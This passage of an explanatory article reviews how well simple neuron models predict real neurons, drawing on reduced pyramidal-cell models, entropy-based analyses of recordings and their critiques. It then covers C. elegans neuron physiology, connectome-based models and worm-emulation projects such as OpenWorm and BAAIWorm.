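The 90 per cent figure may overstate how well the single subunit performs. The extra subunits helped mainly with large rises in voltage, when a neuron is most likely to spike. These rises are rare, so they contribute little to the average. Ujfalussy and colleagues also switched off the cell's spiking mechanism for this comparison.

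In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) used a reduced model to predict spikes. They put seven detailed models of layer 5 pyramidal cells into a simulation of the part of the rat cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, and simulated the movement of one whisker at a time. The reduced model counts the active excitatory synapses and subtracts the active inhibitory ones, weighting each one by its distance from the cell body and how long ago it was active. It subtracts a penalty if the cell has just fired, then converts the total into a probability of firing.

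This model's predictions of whether a cell would fire within 25 milliseconds of the whisker moving were correct 90.9 per cent of the time on average, and 96.7 per cent of the time for the best cell. In one of the detailed models, calcium spikes occurred in the dendrites in 18 per cent of trials, but the reduced model predicted those trials about as well as the others.

Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of five to eight layers to model this type of cell. Their network had to handle a huge variety of inputs, while Bast and colleagues modelled a single situation, the passive movement of a whisker in an anaesthetised rat. Bast and colleagues' reduced model can't account for bursts of spikes, which are more common in awake animals. They expect other situations to need new reduced models, possibly with more features. A neuron may behave simply across the inputs it usually gets in one situation,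 even if its behaviour across all possible inputs is complicated.

Modellers can also keep a few dendrites in a simple model. *Introducing the Dendrify framework for incorporating dendrites to spiking neural networks* describes software for attaching a few dendritic compartments to a leaky integrate-and-fire cell body. A simplified hippocampal neuron built this way reproduces many experimental observations.

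For some purposes, matching individual neurons matters less than whether a network of simple units does the same job. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that few biological details affect which algorithm a brain uses. They compare the other details to the doping of silicon in a computer chip, which is essential but doesn't determine what programs the chip can run. Their examples include point-neuron models of how animals track which way they are facing. Artificial networks trained to track position also develop the mechanism that biologists have found in the fly brain.

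They put dendrites, ion channels and spikes among the details that probably matter less, but admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Their best examples involve simple, well-defined tasks. In vision, researchers don't know what algorithm the brain uses, so they can't yet tell which details it depends on.

### Predicting a neuron from its neighbours

The reduced models of Ujfalussy and Bast imitate simulated cells, whereas the physicist Christopher Lynn analysed recordings of real ones. Lynn posted the analysis in 2025, and *Nature Physics* published it in May 2026 as *Simple input–output dependencies explain neuronal activity*.

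Lynn divided each recording into short time bins and marked every neuron as active or silent in each bin. For a chosen neuron, Lynn then fitted an artificial neuron whose inputs were other neurons in the recording:

P(active) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x is 1 if that neighbour is active in the same bin and 0 if it is silent. The weights are set so that the model matches how often the chosen neuron is active, and how often it is active together with each neighbour. Beyond that, the model contains as few assumptions as possible, so it has no term for combinations of neighbours. Lynn added the inputs one at a time, each time picking the neighbour that left the least uncertainty about the chosen neuron.

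The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a neuron is active in a fraction p of the bins, its entropy per bin is:

S = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Let S_tot be a neuron's entropy when the model has no information about its neighbours, and S_dir the average entropy left when the model is given their activity. The share explained is (S_tot − S_dir)/S_tot. The mouse hippocampus recording covers 1,485 neurons. *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (Safaai and Sabatini, 2026) reports that a typical one is active in about 1.3 per cent of the time bins, which gives an entropy of 0.1 bits per bin. If the model explains 90 per cent of this, 0.01 bits are left, which is the entropy of an event that happens about once in 1,150 bins instead of once in 77.

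A neuron can score high, and so count as simple, even if it responds to combinations of inputs. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each on half the time and independent of the other. If it detects coincidences, firing only when both inputs are on, it scores 100 per cent, because an artificial neuron with a high enough threshold does the same. If it computes XOR, it scores zero, because knowing only one input doesn't help predict the output.

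Lynn's artificial neurons explained more than 90 per cent of the entropy in the mouse hippocampus and visual cortex. In *C. elegans* they explained 62 per cent, with a median of five inputs. Lynn distinguished the direct effects of single neighbours from the effects of combinations of neighbours and from influences that the recording doesn't capture. According to Scientific Frontline, he had expected "a roughly equal percentage" for each. The hippocampal model also predicted how often a neuron was active together with two or three neighbours, although Lynn had fitted it only to pairs. More than 99.8 per cent of these predictions were within experimental error.

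The lower figure for the worm doesn't show that its neurons are more complicated than a mouse's. The unexplained 38 per cent could come from combinations of inputs, delayed effects, neurons missing from the recording or noise. Lynn's method also had far fewer neurons to choose from in the worm. Many worm neurons signal with voltages that vary continuously, so marking them as active or silent loses part of the signal.

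### What a good prediction leaves open

Lynn's method picks as neighbours the neurons in the recording that best predict the chosen neuron, whether or not they have a synapse onto it. If two pyramidal cells received the same thousands of inputs and processed them in the same elaborate way, each would predict the other almost perfectly with a single weight. The score would be close to 100 per cent, but it would not show how either cell processes its inputs.

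Similarly, a model can predict a neuron's output well even if it gets the timing wrong. Safaai and Sabatini simulated a neuron that responded only to coincidences among its inputs one time step earlier, then fitted a model that used only the current inputs. When the inputs changed slowly enough, the model still predicted these delayed coincidences almost perfectly, because each input was usually in the same state as one step before.

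Their main objection is about input combinations that rarely occur. A neuron that computes XOR fires when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so it differs from a neuron that computes OR only when both are on. If that almost never happens, the XOR neuron looks like the simpler OR neuron. They simulated a neuron with eight inputs in four pairs, in which XOR-like combinations within each pair made the neuron more likely to fire. When both members of a pair were on together 0.5 per cent of the time, an artificial neuron captured 91 per cent of the information that the inputs carried about the output. When all combinations were equally common, it captured practically none.

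Safaai and Sabatini then looked for the same effect in the hippocampal recording. They made tables showing how often a neuron was active during each of the eight possible on-off combinations of three neighbours. In 674 of these tables, an artificial neuron captured at least half of the available information. They then recalculated the result as if all eight combinations were equally common, leaving the neuron's responses unchanged. In 324 of the 674 tables, or 48 per cent, the artificial neuron now captured less than half.

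Safaai and Sabatini chose sets of neighbours in which they expected a strong effect, so this isn't an estimate for neurons in general. But the effect didn't depend on that choice. When they chose neighbours without regard to the output neuron, 259 of the 350 tables that had at first looked simple failed the same test. A larger share of tables passed in the visual cortex, 107 of 182 for responses to natural images and 120 of 173 for spontaneous activity. Those tables had only two inputs each, which leaves less room for combinations of inputs to matter.

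The test gives a lot of weight to rare events. In a typical hippocampal table, the rarest combination occurred 0.3 per cent of the time, but the recalculation counted it as 12.5 per cent. The real frequencies are the right ones for predicting what the animal's neurons ordinarily do, and Lynn's result stands for that purpose. The tables also don't show that dendrites combine inputs nonlinearly, because two neighbours that carry the same information will together add less than their separate effects suggest, whatever the dendrites are doing.

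In October 2026, the neuroscientist Nima Dehghani replied to Lynn with an argument about measurement. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) describes an imaginary neuron with six inputs, three on each of two branches. Each input is on half the time. The neuron fires with a probability of 6 per cent, plus 40 percentage points for each branch on which all three inputs are on, so only these three-way coincidences change its chance of firing.

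Dehghani then calculates how additive this neuron looks to observers who see less and less of its input. "Additive" here means that each thing the observer sees has a separate effect, as in Lynn's model.

| What the observer sees | Information about the output | Share that an additive model captures |
|---|---|---|
| All six inputs | 0.157 bits | 55% |
| One total per branch, capped at 2 | 0.029 bits | 96% |
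| The average of the two branch totals | 0.024 bits | 100% |

Even in the first row, single inputs partly predict firing. The neuron fires 21 per cent of the time when a given input is on and 11 per cent when it is off, because an active input makes a full set of three more likely. In the second row, the observer cannot tell two active inputs from three because of the cap. The neuron fires 6 per cent of the time when neither branch is at its cap, 16 per cent when one is and 26 per cent when both are, which looks like simple addition. The last row has only one quantity left, so there is nothing for it to combine with.

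Coarser measurement doesn't always have this effect. When Dehghani weighted the two branches 60 to 40 instead of equally and fitted a straight-line model, the additive share fell from 98.9 to 78.4 per cent.

The example doesn't explain Lynn's figures. Dehghani's percentages are shares of the information the observer still has, while Lynn's are shares of the neuron's total entropy. By Lynn's measure, the imaginary neuron would score 13.6 per cent in the first row and 3.7 per cent in the last, far below 90. Dehghani points this out and says the example isn't meant as a model of the recordings.

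Dehghani also shows that Lynn's high scores limit how much a hidden variable, such as the voltage in a dendrite, can add. If a neuron's neighbours account for 90 per cent of its entropy, a hidden variable can add at most the remaining 10 per cent. For the worm, the limit is 38 per cent. These limits apply only to predicting the same on-or-off activity under the same conditions. A neuron that combines its inputs nonlinearly can still have a high score, because a recorded neighbour may already carry the result of the same combination.

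Lynn showed that a weighted sum of a few neighbours predicts most of the binned activity in these mouse recordings, so a more detailed model could improve that prediction only a little. Dehghani, Safaai and Sabatini showed that such a prediction doesn't reveal how a neuron turns its synaptic inputs into spikes. To find that out, researchers would have to record a neuron's synaptic inputs along with its output.

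### Three standards for a simple model

Whether a simple model is good enough depends on its purpose. The easiest standard to meet is predicting a neuron's ordinary activity, meaning its activity under the conditions in which researchers recorded it or fitted the model. Lynn's artificial neurons do this well for the mouse and less well for the worm, and Bast and colleagues' reduced model does it for a whisker movement under anaesthesia.

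Predicting responses to perturbation is harder, because silencing or stimulating neurons can produce combinations of activity that were rare or absent in the original data. The weights in Lynn's model could give badly wrong predictions here. If two neurons are active together only because they share inputs, silencing one won't affect the other, but the model will predict that it does. Researchers have measured responses to perturbation directly in the worm by stimulating neurons one at a time.

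Bast and colleagues had partial success using reduced models to predict the effects of perturbations. Silencing a group of neurons deep in the cortex makes layer 5 cells respond to fewer whiskers, and the reduced models reproduced this. But when the team weakened the NMDA receptors in a detailed model, they had to refit the reduced model's weights. So a reduced model that can predict the effects of changing a cell's input may not predict the effects of changing the cell itself. Dehghani suggests testing simple models further by inhibiting single branches or changing how inputs cluster on them.

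Supporting learning is a different requirement, because the model's weights have to change as the real synapses would. Bicknell and Häusser's learning rule uses the voltage at each synapse, but a point neuron has only one voltage for the whole cell. The ELM neuron and the digital twin used in TwinProp can both predict spikes very accurately, but they are trained with backpropagation, which doesn't show how a real neuron's synapses would change. A brain emulation would have to meet this requirement as well as the other two, since a copy that learned differently from the original would gradually stop behaving like it.

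## What worm neurons do and why the wiring does not predict it

According to the worm argument, C. elegans has not been emulated because its neurons are complex. Researchers can now check this quite directly by recording from single neurons and by stimulating them one at a time to see which others respond.

### Signals without sodium channels

In most animals, spikes depend on voltage-gated sodium channels, pores that open as the voltage rises and let in sodium ions, which raise the voltage further. Nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*, lack both families of these channels, according to the review *Eukaryotic Voltage-Gated Sodium Channels*. Most worm neurons seem to signal without spikes, using graded potentials, which are voltages that vary continuously. The higher the voltage, the more transmitter the neuron releases.

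Graded signals fade with distance, but worm neurons are short, in an animal only a millimetre long, and leak little current, so a voltage change at one end should reach the other without much loss. Electrode recordings from a taste neuron, ASER, showed nearly the same voltage throughout the cell. A point neuron is therefore a much better model of ASER than of a pyramidal cell.

Biologists long believed that worm neurons did not spike. *C. elegans AWA Olfactory Neurons Fire Calcium-Mediated All-or-None Action Potentials* (Liu, Kidd and colleagues, 2018) reported that AWA, a neuron that detects food odours, spikes when injected with current. Calcium channels start each spike and potassium channels end it. According to Rockefeller University's *In tiny worms, researchers find spiking neurons*, AWA normally gives a graded response and spikes only rarely, when the stimulus is growing. Spiking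 at those times would suit a worm crawling towards the source of a smell.

Two motor neurons that control defecation, AVL and DVB, also fire calcium spikes. *C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized action potentials* describes how a spike travels along AVL's axon and sets off a precisely timed spike in DVB through an electrical junction. Other worm neurons respond in an all-or-none way when experimenters inject current, so more of them may turn out to fire spikes.

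Some neurons that don't spike are bistable, meaning their voltage tends to settle at one of two levels. One example is the interneuron AIA, which combines signals from several sensory neurons. AIA responded unreliably when researchers stimulated only the sensory neuron AWA, but reliably when several sensory neurons were active together. *Reliability of an interneuron response depends on an integrated sensory state* compares this to an AND gate, which switches on only if all its inputs are on. An artificial neuron with a high threshold can do the same. A bistable cell can also stay in one state after the input ends, so a model would need to give it about one bit of memory.

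### Several functions in one cell

The interneuron RIA is harder to fit into a point-neuron model. Hendricks, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Compartmentalized calcium dynamics in a C. elegans interneuron encode head movement*, found that different parts of this cell can be active at different times. As the worm crawls and swings its head, calcium rises in one segment of RIA's axon when the head bends towards the belly and in another when it bends towards the back. The motor neurons that bend the head cause these changes by releasing acetylcholine onto the nearby segment.

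A third part of the cell receives signals from sensory neurons. The review *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* explains that these signals alter activity in the two head-movement segments, which biases the next bend and lets the worm steer towards an odour. A model with three compartments can represent one segment being active while the other is quiet, but a model with a single voltage for the whole cell can't.

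There is fairly good evidence that RIA's compartments affect the worm's behaviour. Disrupting their separate calcium signals changes how far the worm bends its head. In *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Ouellette, Desrochers and colleagues (2018) blocked transmitter release from RIA and found that worms no longer turned their heads normally in response to a stimulus on one side. But they also found that RIA's response to the stimulus depended on head position even without the cell's own movement signals, so smell and posture seem to be partly combined before the signals reach RIA.

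Evolution may favour using cells in this way when a nervous system is small. The worm's neurons fall into only 118 classes, mostly left-right pairs, and they control feeding, egg-laying, defecation and movement in every direction. A mammal could use separate groups of neurons to track two directions of head movement and compare each with a smell. In the worm, one pair of RIA cells does much of this. Nobody knows how common compartments like RIA's are in the worm, but if RIA is typical, a worm neuron may do more different things than a neuron in a large brain, despite being smaller and having far fewer synapses.

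A neuron can also have several functions without being complicated inside. AVJ, for example, appears to have a role in egg-laying and in both forward and backward movement. It could do this just by connecting to several circuits, as a unit in a small artificial network may contribute to many outputs. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) finds that pathways from different senses converge throughout the worm's network, and notes that the functions of many neurons are still unknown.

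### What the wiring diagram omits

A connectome doesn't reliably show whether a connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is or how quickly it acts. Gene activity offers some clues by showing which transmitters a neuron makes and which receptors it has, but these clues can mislead. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule.

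The wiring diagram leaves out the ion channels that determine whether a neuron is graded, bistable or spiking. It is also fixed, so it does not show changes in the worm's internal state. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded neurons across the brain as worms moved and found that some neurons changed which behaviour they represented when the animal's state changed.

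Neuropeptides also let neurons communicate away from their synapses, which is called extrasynaptic signalling. A neuron releases them from containers called dense-core vesicles, and they drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Electron microscope images of synapses don't show which cells receive these signals.

Worm neurons may also do a great deal of signalling through peptides, outside their synapses. Biologists tested 55,384 possible combinations of worm peptides and receptors outside the animal and found 461 pairs in which the peptide activated the receptor. The peptides in these pairs come from 55 genes and the receptors from 56, in 148 gene combinations. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* uses the results to draw a second, "wireless" network, which links two neurons if the first makes a peptide, the second has a receptor for it, and they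 are in suitable places. On average, a neuron has more of these links than synaptic ones. The links are only possible routes, because a peptide that activates a receptor in a dish may never reach it in the worm at a high enough concentration.

### Stimulating neurons one at a time

To find out where signals go, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms whose neurons all contained a light-sensitive protein system and a calcium indicator. Light on the protein system activates the neuron, and the indicator glows more brightly as calcium rises, which gives a rough measure of activity. The team immobilised each worm and aimed a laser at a single neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while filming the rest of the head. They moved on to another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes.

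Measurements from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, passed a strict test for a functional connection, meaning that stimulating the first neuron consistently changed the activity of the second. The other 94 per cent may include connected pairs, because many pairs passed neither this test nor a separate one for a consistent lack of response. Even in connected pairs, the response varied between trials in size and timing, and sometimes in sign.

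The wiring did predict some of this. Neurons joined by a synapse were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell as the shortest path between two neurons got longer. But a large fraction of pairs with a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and some pairs showed strong responses that almost nothing in the wiring suggested.

Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, its sign from gene activity and its timing from standard assumptions, and let the signals spread along every path. They scored the predicted responses with R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a model that just predicts the average response for every pair. The simulation scored below 0. When they fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements without adding connections, the score improved but was still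 poor.

Extrasynaptic signalling explained part of the mismatch. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release the contents of dense-core vesicles. The effect was particularly clear for the neuron RID, which has few outgoing synapses, all weak, but drew responses from many neurons in normal worms. Three types of neuron that should not have responded, judging by the wiring, had receptors for RID's peptides, and their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants.

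In a wider search, the team found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants. Signals between these pairs travelled about as fast as signals between other pairs, sometimes in under a second, so peptides can carry fast signals as well as adjust the worm's general state over minutes. These pairs make up about 4 per cent of the functional connections in normal worms, but the true share is probably larger because the search missed any pair that communicates through both synapses and peptides.

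The mutants also provide a rough test of how much of the mismatch peptides can explain. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, but still poorly, which suggests that peptides were not the main cause. The predictions must have had other errors, perhaps in the strengths, signs and timing of the connections or in how the model represented each neuron.

The experiment also has limits as evidence about healthy, moving worms. The engineered animals crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signalling may differ too. Because the team stimulated only one neuron at a time, they could not test how neurons combine several inputs.

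### A model that uses only the known synapses

Two of the people behind this field's main results, Andrew Leifer of the 2023 study and his colleague Matthew Creamer, have since shown that the wiring predicts much more than it first seemed to. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, fitted a linear dynamical model to the stimulation recordings. In simplified form, it is:

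x(t + 1) = A·x(t) + u(t) + noise

Here x is a list of every neuron's activity, u is the stimulation and A is a table of weights. The weight from one neuron to another must be zero unless the connectome shows a synapse between them. Each unit only takes a weighted sum, without the fixed function that an artificial neuron applies afterwards.

Such a model can still produce responses that don't match the wiring diagram. Suppose neuron P excites Q with a weight of 0.5, and Q excites R with a weight of 0.4. If P's activity rises by 1 for a single step, Q rises by 0.5 and then R by 0.2, although P has no synapse onto R. If P also has a direct synapse onto R with a weight of −0.2, R first falls by 0.2 and then rises by 0.2, so its average response is zero. An experimenter who averaged over the whole period, as Randi and colleagues did in their map, could find no response between two neurons that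 share a synapse.

Creamer and colleagues tested the fitted model on held-out worms. It predicted responses to stimulation 92 per cent as well as one animal's responses predicted another's. Models with equally few connections but shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that aren't in the connectome did not help. "Most signaling is happening along the wires," Leifer says in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*.

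The 92 per cent is the model's correlation with the responses in new worms, as a percentage of the correlation between two groups of worms. It is not the share of the worm's activity that the model explained. If the two groups' responses had a correlation of 0.5, for instance, the model's correlation would be 0.46. This is a fair way to score a model, because no model of an average worm can predict noise or one animal's peculiarities. But it is more lenient than the R² in the 2023 study, which was lowered by both, so some of the apparent improvement is due to the change of measure.

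The result also doesn't rule out an important role for peptides. The worm's network is so densely connected that short chains of synapses link most neurons, and a fitted model could use such a chain to reproduce a signal that actually travels by peptide. For example, RID can reach in two or three steps the neurons that respond to it, though only through synapses that appear in one of four mapped worms. Creamer told The Transmitter that wireless signalling may be very important for individual connections even if it accounts for little of the total, and that differences between animals could hide some of it.

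A good linear fit doesn't show that the neurons are linear, either. Almost any smooth system responds roughly linearly to a small push, and the experiment gave the network one modest push at a time. It would have missed most of what AIA does, because AIA needs several inputs at once. Worms also habituate to taps, and Smart and colleagues showed that a purely linear system can't habituate. So a model of the whole animal needs more than a linear system, even if the only additions are a slow memory and a threshold in some cells.

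### Predicting unrecorded neurons and future activity

Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, asked whether the wiring could predict neurons that a model had never seen. They used recordings of 170 neurons from 21 worms that were smelling or tasting three chemicals. Every neuron in the model is a leaky integrator with one voltage:

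τ·dv/dt = −v + v_rest + (inputs from synapses and senses)

The voltage v drifts back towards its resting level, v_rest, at a speed set by the time constant τ. Mi and colleagues fitted τ, v_rest and the signs of the connections to the data, and in some versions the connection strengths as well. Then, for each of 107 left-right pairs of neurons, they removed the pair from the data, refitted the model and compared its prediction for the missing pair with the real recording.

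They tried two kinds of synapse. In the simpler kind, the input depends only on the sender's voltage. In the more realistic kind, it also depends on the receiver's voltage, because the current weakens as the receiver approaches the voltage the synapse is driving it towards.

| What the model knew about the wiring | Correlation, simple synapses | Correlation, realistic synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; any neuron could connect to any other | −0.10 | 0.08 |
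| Which neurons connect | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Which neurons connect, and the number of synapses | Not tested | 0.32 |

The connectome clearly helped, but a correlation of 0.32 corresponds to only about 10 per cent of the variance. Changing the synapse model also made a big difference, and it requires only one subtraction and one multiplication per synapse at each step. Mi and colleagues caution that the realistic version may have done better partly because it was easier to fit.

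When they predicted recordings from new worms instead, every version had a correlation between 0.44 and 0.47, with or without the connectome. A model with the wrong wiring can match the neurons it was fitted to about as well as one with the right wiring, but then fail to predict the others. This is a serious problem for working out the missing parameters from recordings alone. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, have started to develop a theory of how many solutions remain when modellers know the wiring but not the properties of individual neurons.

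Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, left out the connectome. They pooled eight sets of recordings from 284 worms and trained standard artificial networks to predict each neuron's activity two-thirds of a second ahead. A baseline that repeats the current value had an average squared error of 0.0354, and a linear model did practically no better, at 0.0353. Among the larger networks, only the recurrent ones, which carry a memory from step to step, beat the baseline.

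Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the data cut prediction error by a factor of about 1.57 for the type of network that improved fastest. Such gains don't show that a network predicts well, because feedforward networks, which have no memory, also improved steadily with more data but never matched the rule that repeats the current value. None of the networks could predict activity far into the future.

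These three results are compatible because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Creamer and colleagues predicted the response to a known stimulus. Mi and colleagues predicted the activity of a neuron they had never recorded. Simeon and colleagues predicted spontaneous changes, some of which may depend on unrecorded factors such as hunger or the recent past. Lynn's artificial neurons explained 62 per cent of the entropy in worm recordings, but on the easier task of predicting a neuron's activity from that of others at the same moment.

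### How much of the gap comes from complicated cells

Unmeasured parameters explain most of the gap between the activity predicted from wiring and the measured activity in one well-tested case, the average response to stimulating a single neuron in an immobilised worm. Creamer and colleagues closed most of that gap by fitting the connection weights in a model whose units are simpler than artificial neurons. Mi and colleagues' version of the connectome has 3,464 chemical and 1,031 electrical connections, so even their simple model needs about 4,500 connection strengths, plus a sign for each chemical connection and a time constant and resting voltage for each neuron.

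The complexity of individual neurons also explains part of why the wiring does not predict their activity. Whatever connection weights are used, a model that gives RIA a single voltage cannot track two head movements separately, and a linear model of AIA cannot respond only when it receives several inputs. How much these cells contribute to the whole worm's behaviour is still unclear, because nobody has stimulated large numbers of neurons in combination while the animal moves freely.

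Simulating these details would not take much computing power, however. Suppose each of the 302 neurons had three compartments, as RIA does, and each compartment needed 100 operations per time step, with 10,000 steps per second. That takes about 900 million FLOP/s. The 4,500 connections, at ten operations per step, add 450 million. Peptides act more slowly, so 100 updates a second should be enough. Calculating the effect of all 148 combinations of peptide and receptor genes for every neuron, at ten operations each, would add another 45 million.

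The total is about 1.4 billion FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the 18 billion needed for the LessWrong commenter's fully connected network. Even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, the model would still run on a single modern graphics card. So the worm's neurons can be more complicated than the wiring suggests, and simulating the worm would still take little computing power. Dalrymple compared the connectome to a circuit diagram without component symbols, which fits this evidence well, since modellers mostly lack the values to put into the equations.

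## Attempts to build a working model of the worm

The worm models of the past 35 years run easily but rely heavily on guesses, as we would expect if modellers mostly lack the values to put into their equations.

### From the first models to OpenWorm

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a physical model of the worm's crawling in 1991. Later that decade, groups at the University of Oregon and in Japan planned much fuller models based on the 1986 connectome, but neither group finished one. Hiroshima University's Virtual C. elegans project got further in 2004. Its simulated worm responded to a virtual poke on the head but, according to Asterisk, did little else. The team knew which neurons were connected but not their electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values for those properties that produced the right response.

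Two more ambitious projects were under way by 2011. One, David Dalrymple's Nemaload at MIT, relied on optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons respond to light. Dalrymple planned to stimulate neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the rest of the nervous system reacted. He left the project in 2012, long before he had the data he needed.

The other project, OpenWorm, grew out of a tweet on 1 January 2010, in which the engineer Giovanni Idili made a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student in San Diego, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had put together a team. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe the aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The team built a model of the nervous system and a soft body that moves through simulated fluid. In 2015 Larson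 told CNN that they were "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to their goal.

OpenWorm is still running. According to its roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026), all 302 neurons in the model are identical, with ion channels based on recordings from muscle. The neurons drive 95 muscles, but the body sends no signals back, so the simulated worm can't sense anything. A standard run covers 15 milliseconds of the worm's life. The movement matches real worms' speed, body curvature and wave frequency to within 15 per cent, according to the roadmap, but a crawling worm takes a second or more to complete one wave, so 15 milliseconds is too short for a serious test. The software for comparing the model with real worms was also broken when the roadmap came out in February. The project aimed to have 128 distinct classes of neuron by September 2026 and a worm that responds to touch by December.

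### BAAIWorm

The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team at Peking University published in December 2024. It simulates 136 neurons, dividing each into compartments less than two micrometres long and using 14 types of ion channel. For five neurons, the team checked the model against patch-clamp recordings, which measure a cell's electrical behaviour through a fine glass electrode. They couldn't check the other 131 this way, so they sorted them into functional groups and gave them values based on those of the five.

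A weakness of this method, according to OpenWorm's roadmap, is that two neurons in the same functional group may have different ion channels. OpenWorm plans to assign channels according to the genes active in each class of neuron. That should be an improvement, although gene activity is also an imperfect guide to how a neuron behaves.

The team used a program to adjust the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings from real worms. The program could make a synapse excitatory or inhibitory regardless of which transmitter it uses.

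Zanichelli and colleagues compared the correlations between neurons in the model with those in real worms, and report a mean squared error of 0.076. The square root of this is about 0.28, so if two neurons had a correlation of 0.5 in the real worm, the model might typically give them 0.2 or 0.8. That is a fair match, but the program could change so many connections that many different sets of connection strengths would probably have produced it. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model has the worm's real connection strengths.

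The simulated body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles, surrounded by fluid. The network receives the concentration of food at the worm's position and activates the muscles, which move the worm and so change the concentration the network receives next. The team simplified the forces between body and fluid enough to run the body in real time, at 30 frames per second.

The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. When the team removed the neurons' branches, their synapses or the electrical junctions between them, the network's activity changed and the worm no longer moved forward properly. So the movement depends on the model's neurons and wiring. It is harder to tell whether it depends on them in the same way as in a living worm, because a model can be trained to move well without working as the animal does, as a simulated fly body driven by a worm's connectome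 shows.

BAAIWorm's connections are fixed, so it does not learn, whereas real worms can learn to seek out a smell or temperature they have experienced with food. The model also lacks neuropeptides, and it does not feed, lay eggs or sleep. It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, or 45 per cent, although National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes it as simulating the entire nervous system. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) more accurately calls it a model of a sensorimotor circuit.

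### Other recent models

Other groups have given up some detail to cover more of the nervous system or to study one behaviour closely. *modWorm*, the software behind the University of Washington thesis *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, combines the complete connectome with seven modules for processes such as muscle activity and feedback from the body. Its worm crawls forwards and backwards, and turns or avoids things when stimulated at the right times. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion*, from 2025, studies the rhythm of crawling with a much simpler body of 13 rigid rods and 12 pairs of muscles.

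*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) models the neurons that switch the worm between crawling forwards and backwards. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (September 2026) represents each neuron as a single compartment with a graded voltage.

In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (October 2026), Rosen, Gaurav and Yi simulated all 302 of the worm's neurons on one neuromorphic chip, a processor designed to imitate networks of spiking neurons. They started from an OpenWorm model, modelled every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit and set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses. They left out the muscles and the body. They stimulated the two PLM neurons, which sense touch near the tail, for 300 milliseconds.

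The chip finished in 0.026 seconds, about 12 times faster than a real worm's nervous system and 1,200 times faster than conventional software on a small graphics processor. But only the two PLM neurons fired spikes, and 284 of the 302 neurons showed no voltage change. A real worm would usually hurry forwards after a touch near its tail. The model still lacks most of the worm's parameter values. Rosen and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the chip with the conventional simulation, so their results don't show how closely either resembles a worm.

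### How close the models come to an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues require a "minimal brain emulation" to include nearly all neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, have diverse cell types, use at least point neurons and work at the timescale of spikes, as summarised in State of Brain Emulation Report's *Research Report* (2025). The full report sets the threshold for a "whole brain" at 90 per cent of neurons, while the online summary uses 95 per cent. For the worm, these thresholds come to 272 and 287 neurons.

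| Requirement | OpenWorm, early 2026 | BAAIWorm | Rosen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all neurons | Yes, 302 | No, 136 | Yes, 302 |
| Accurate connectome | Yes | Yes, with fitted strengths | Yes, with synapse counts as strengths |
| Diverse cell types | No, all identical | Partly; five cells checked, the rest grouped | No, all identical |
| At least point neurons | Yes | Yes, many compartments each | Yes |
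| Timescale of spikes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three meets every requirement, but a team that extended BAAIWorm to the other 166 neurons would come close. That could happen fairly soon, but it would be less of an achievement than it sounds. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that the minimum doesn't measure accuracy, so a model with all the right parts and the wrong values would pass. The minimum also doesn't require learning or neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how neurons behave. The report rates these separately. It scored models of several species on ten such scales, and none did well on all of them.

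### The worm as a gauge for forecasts

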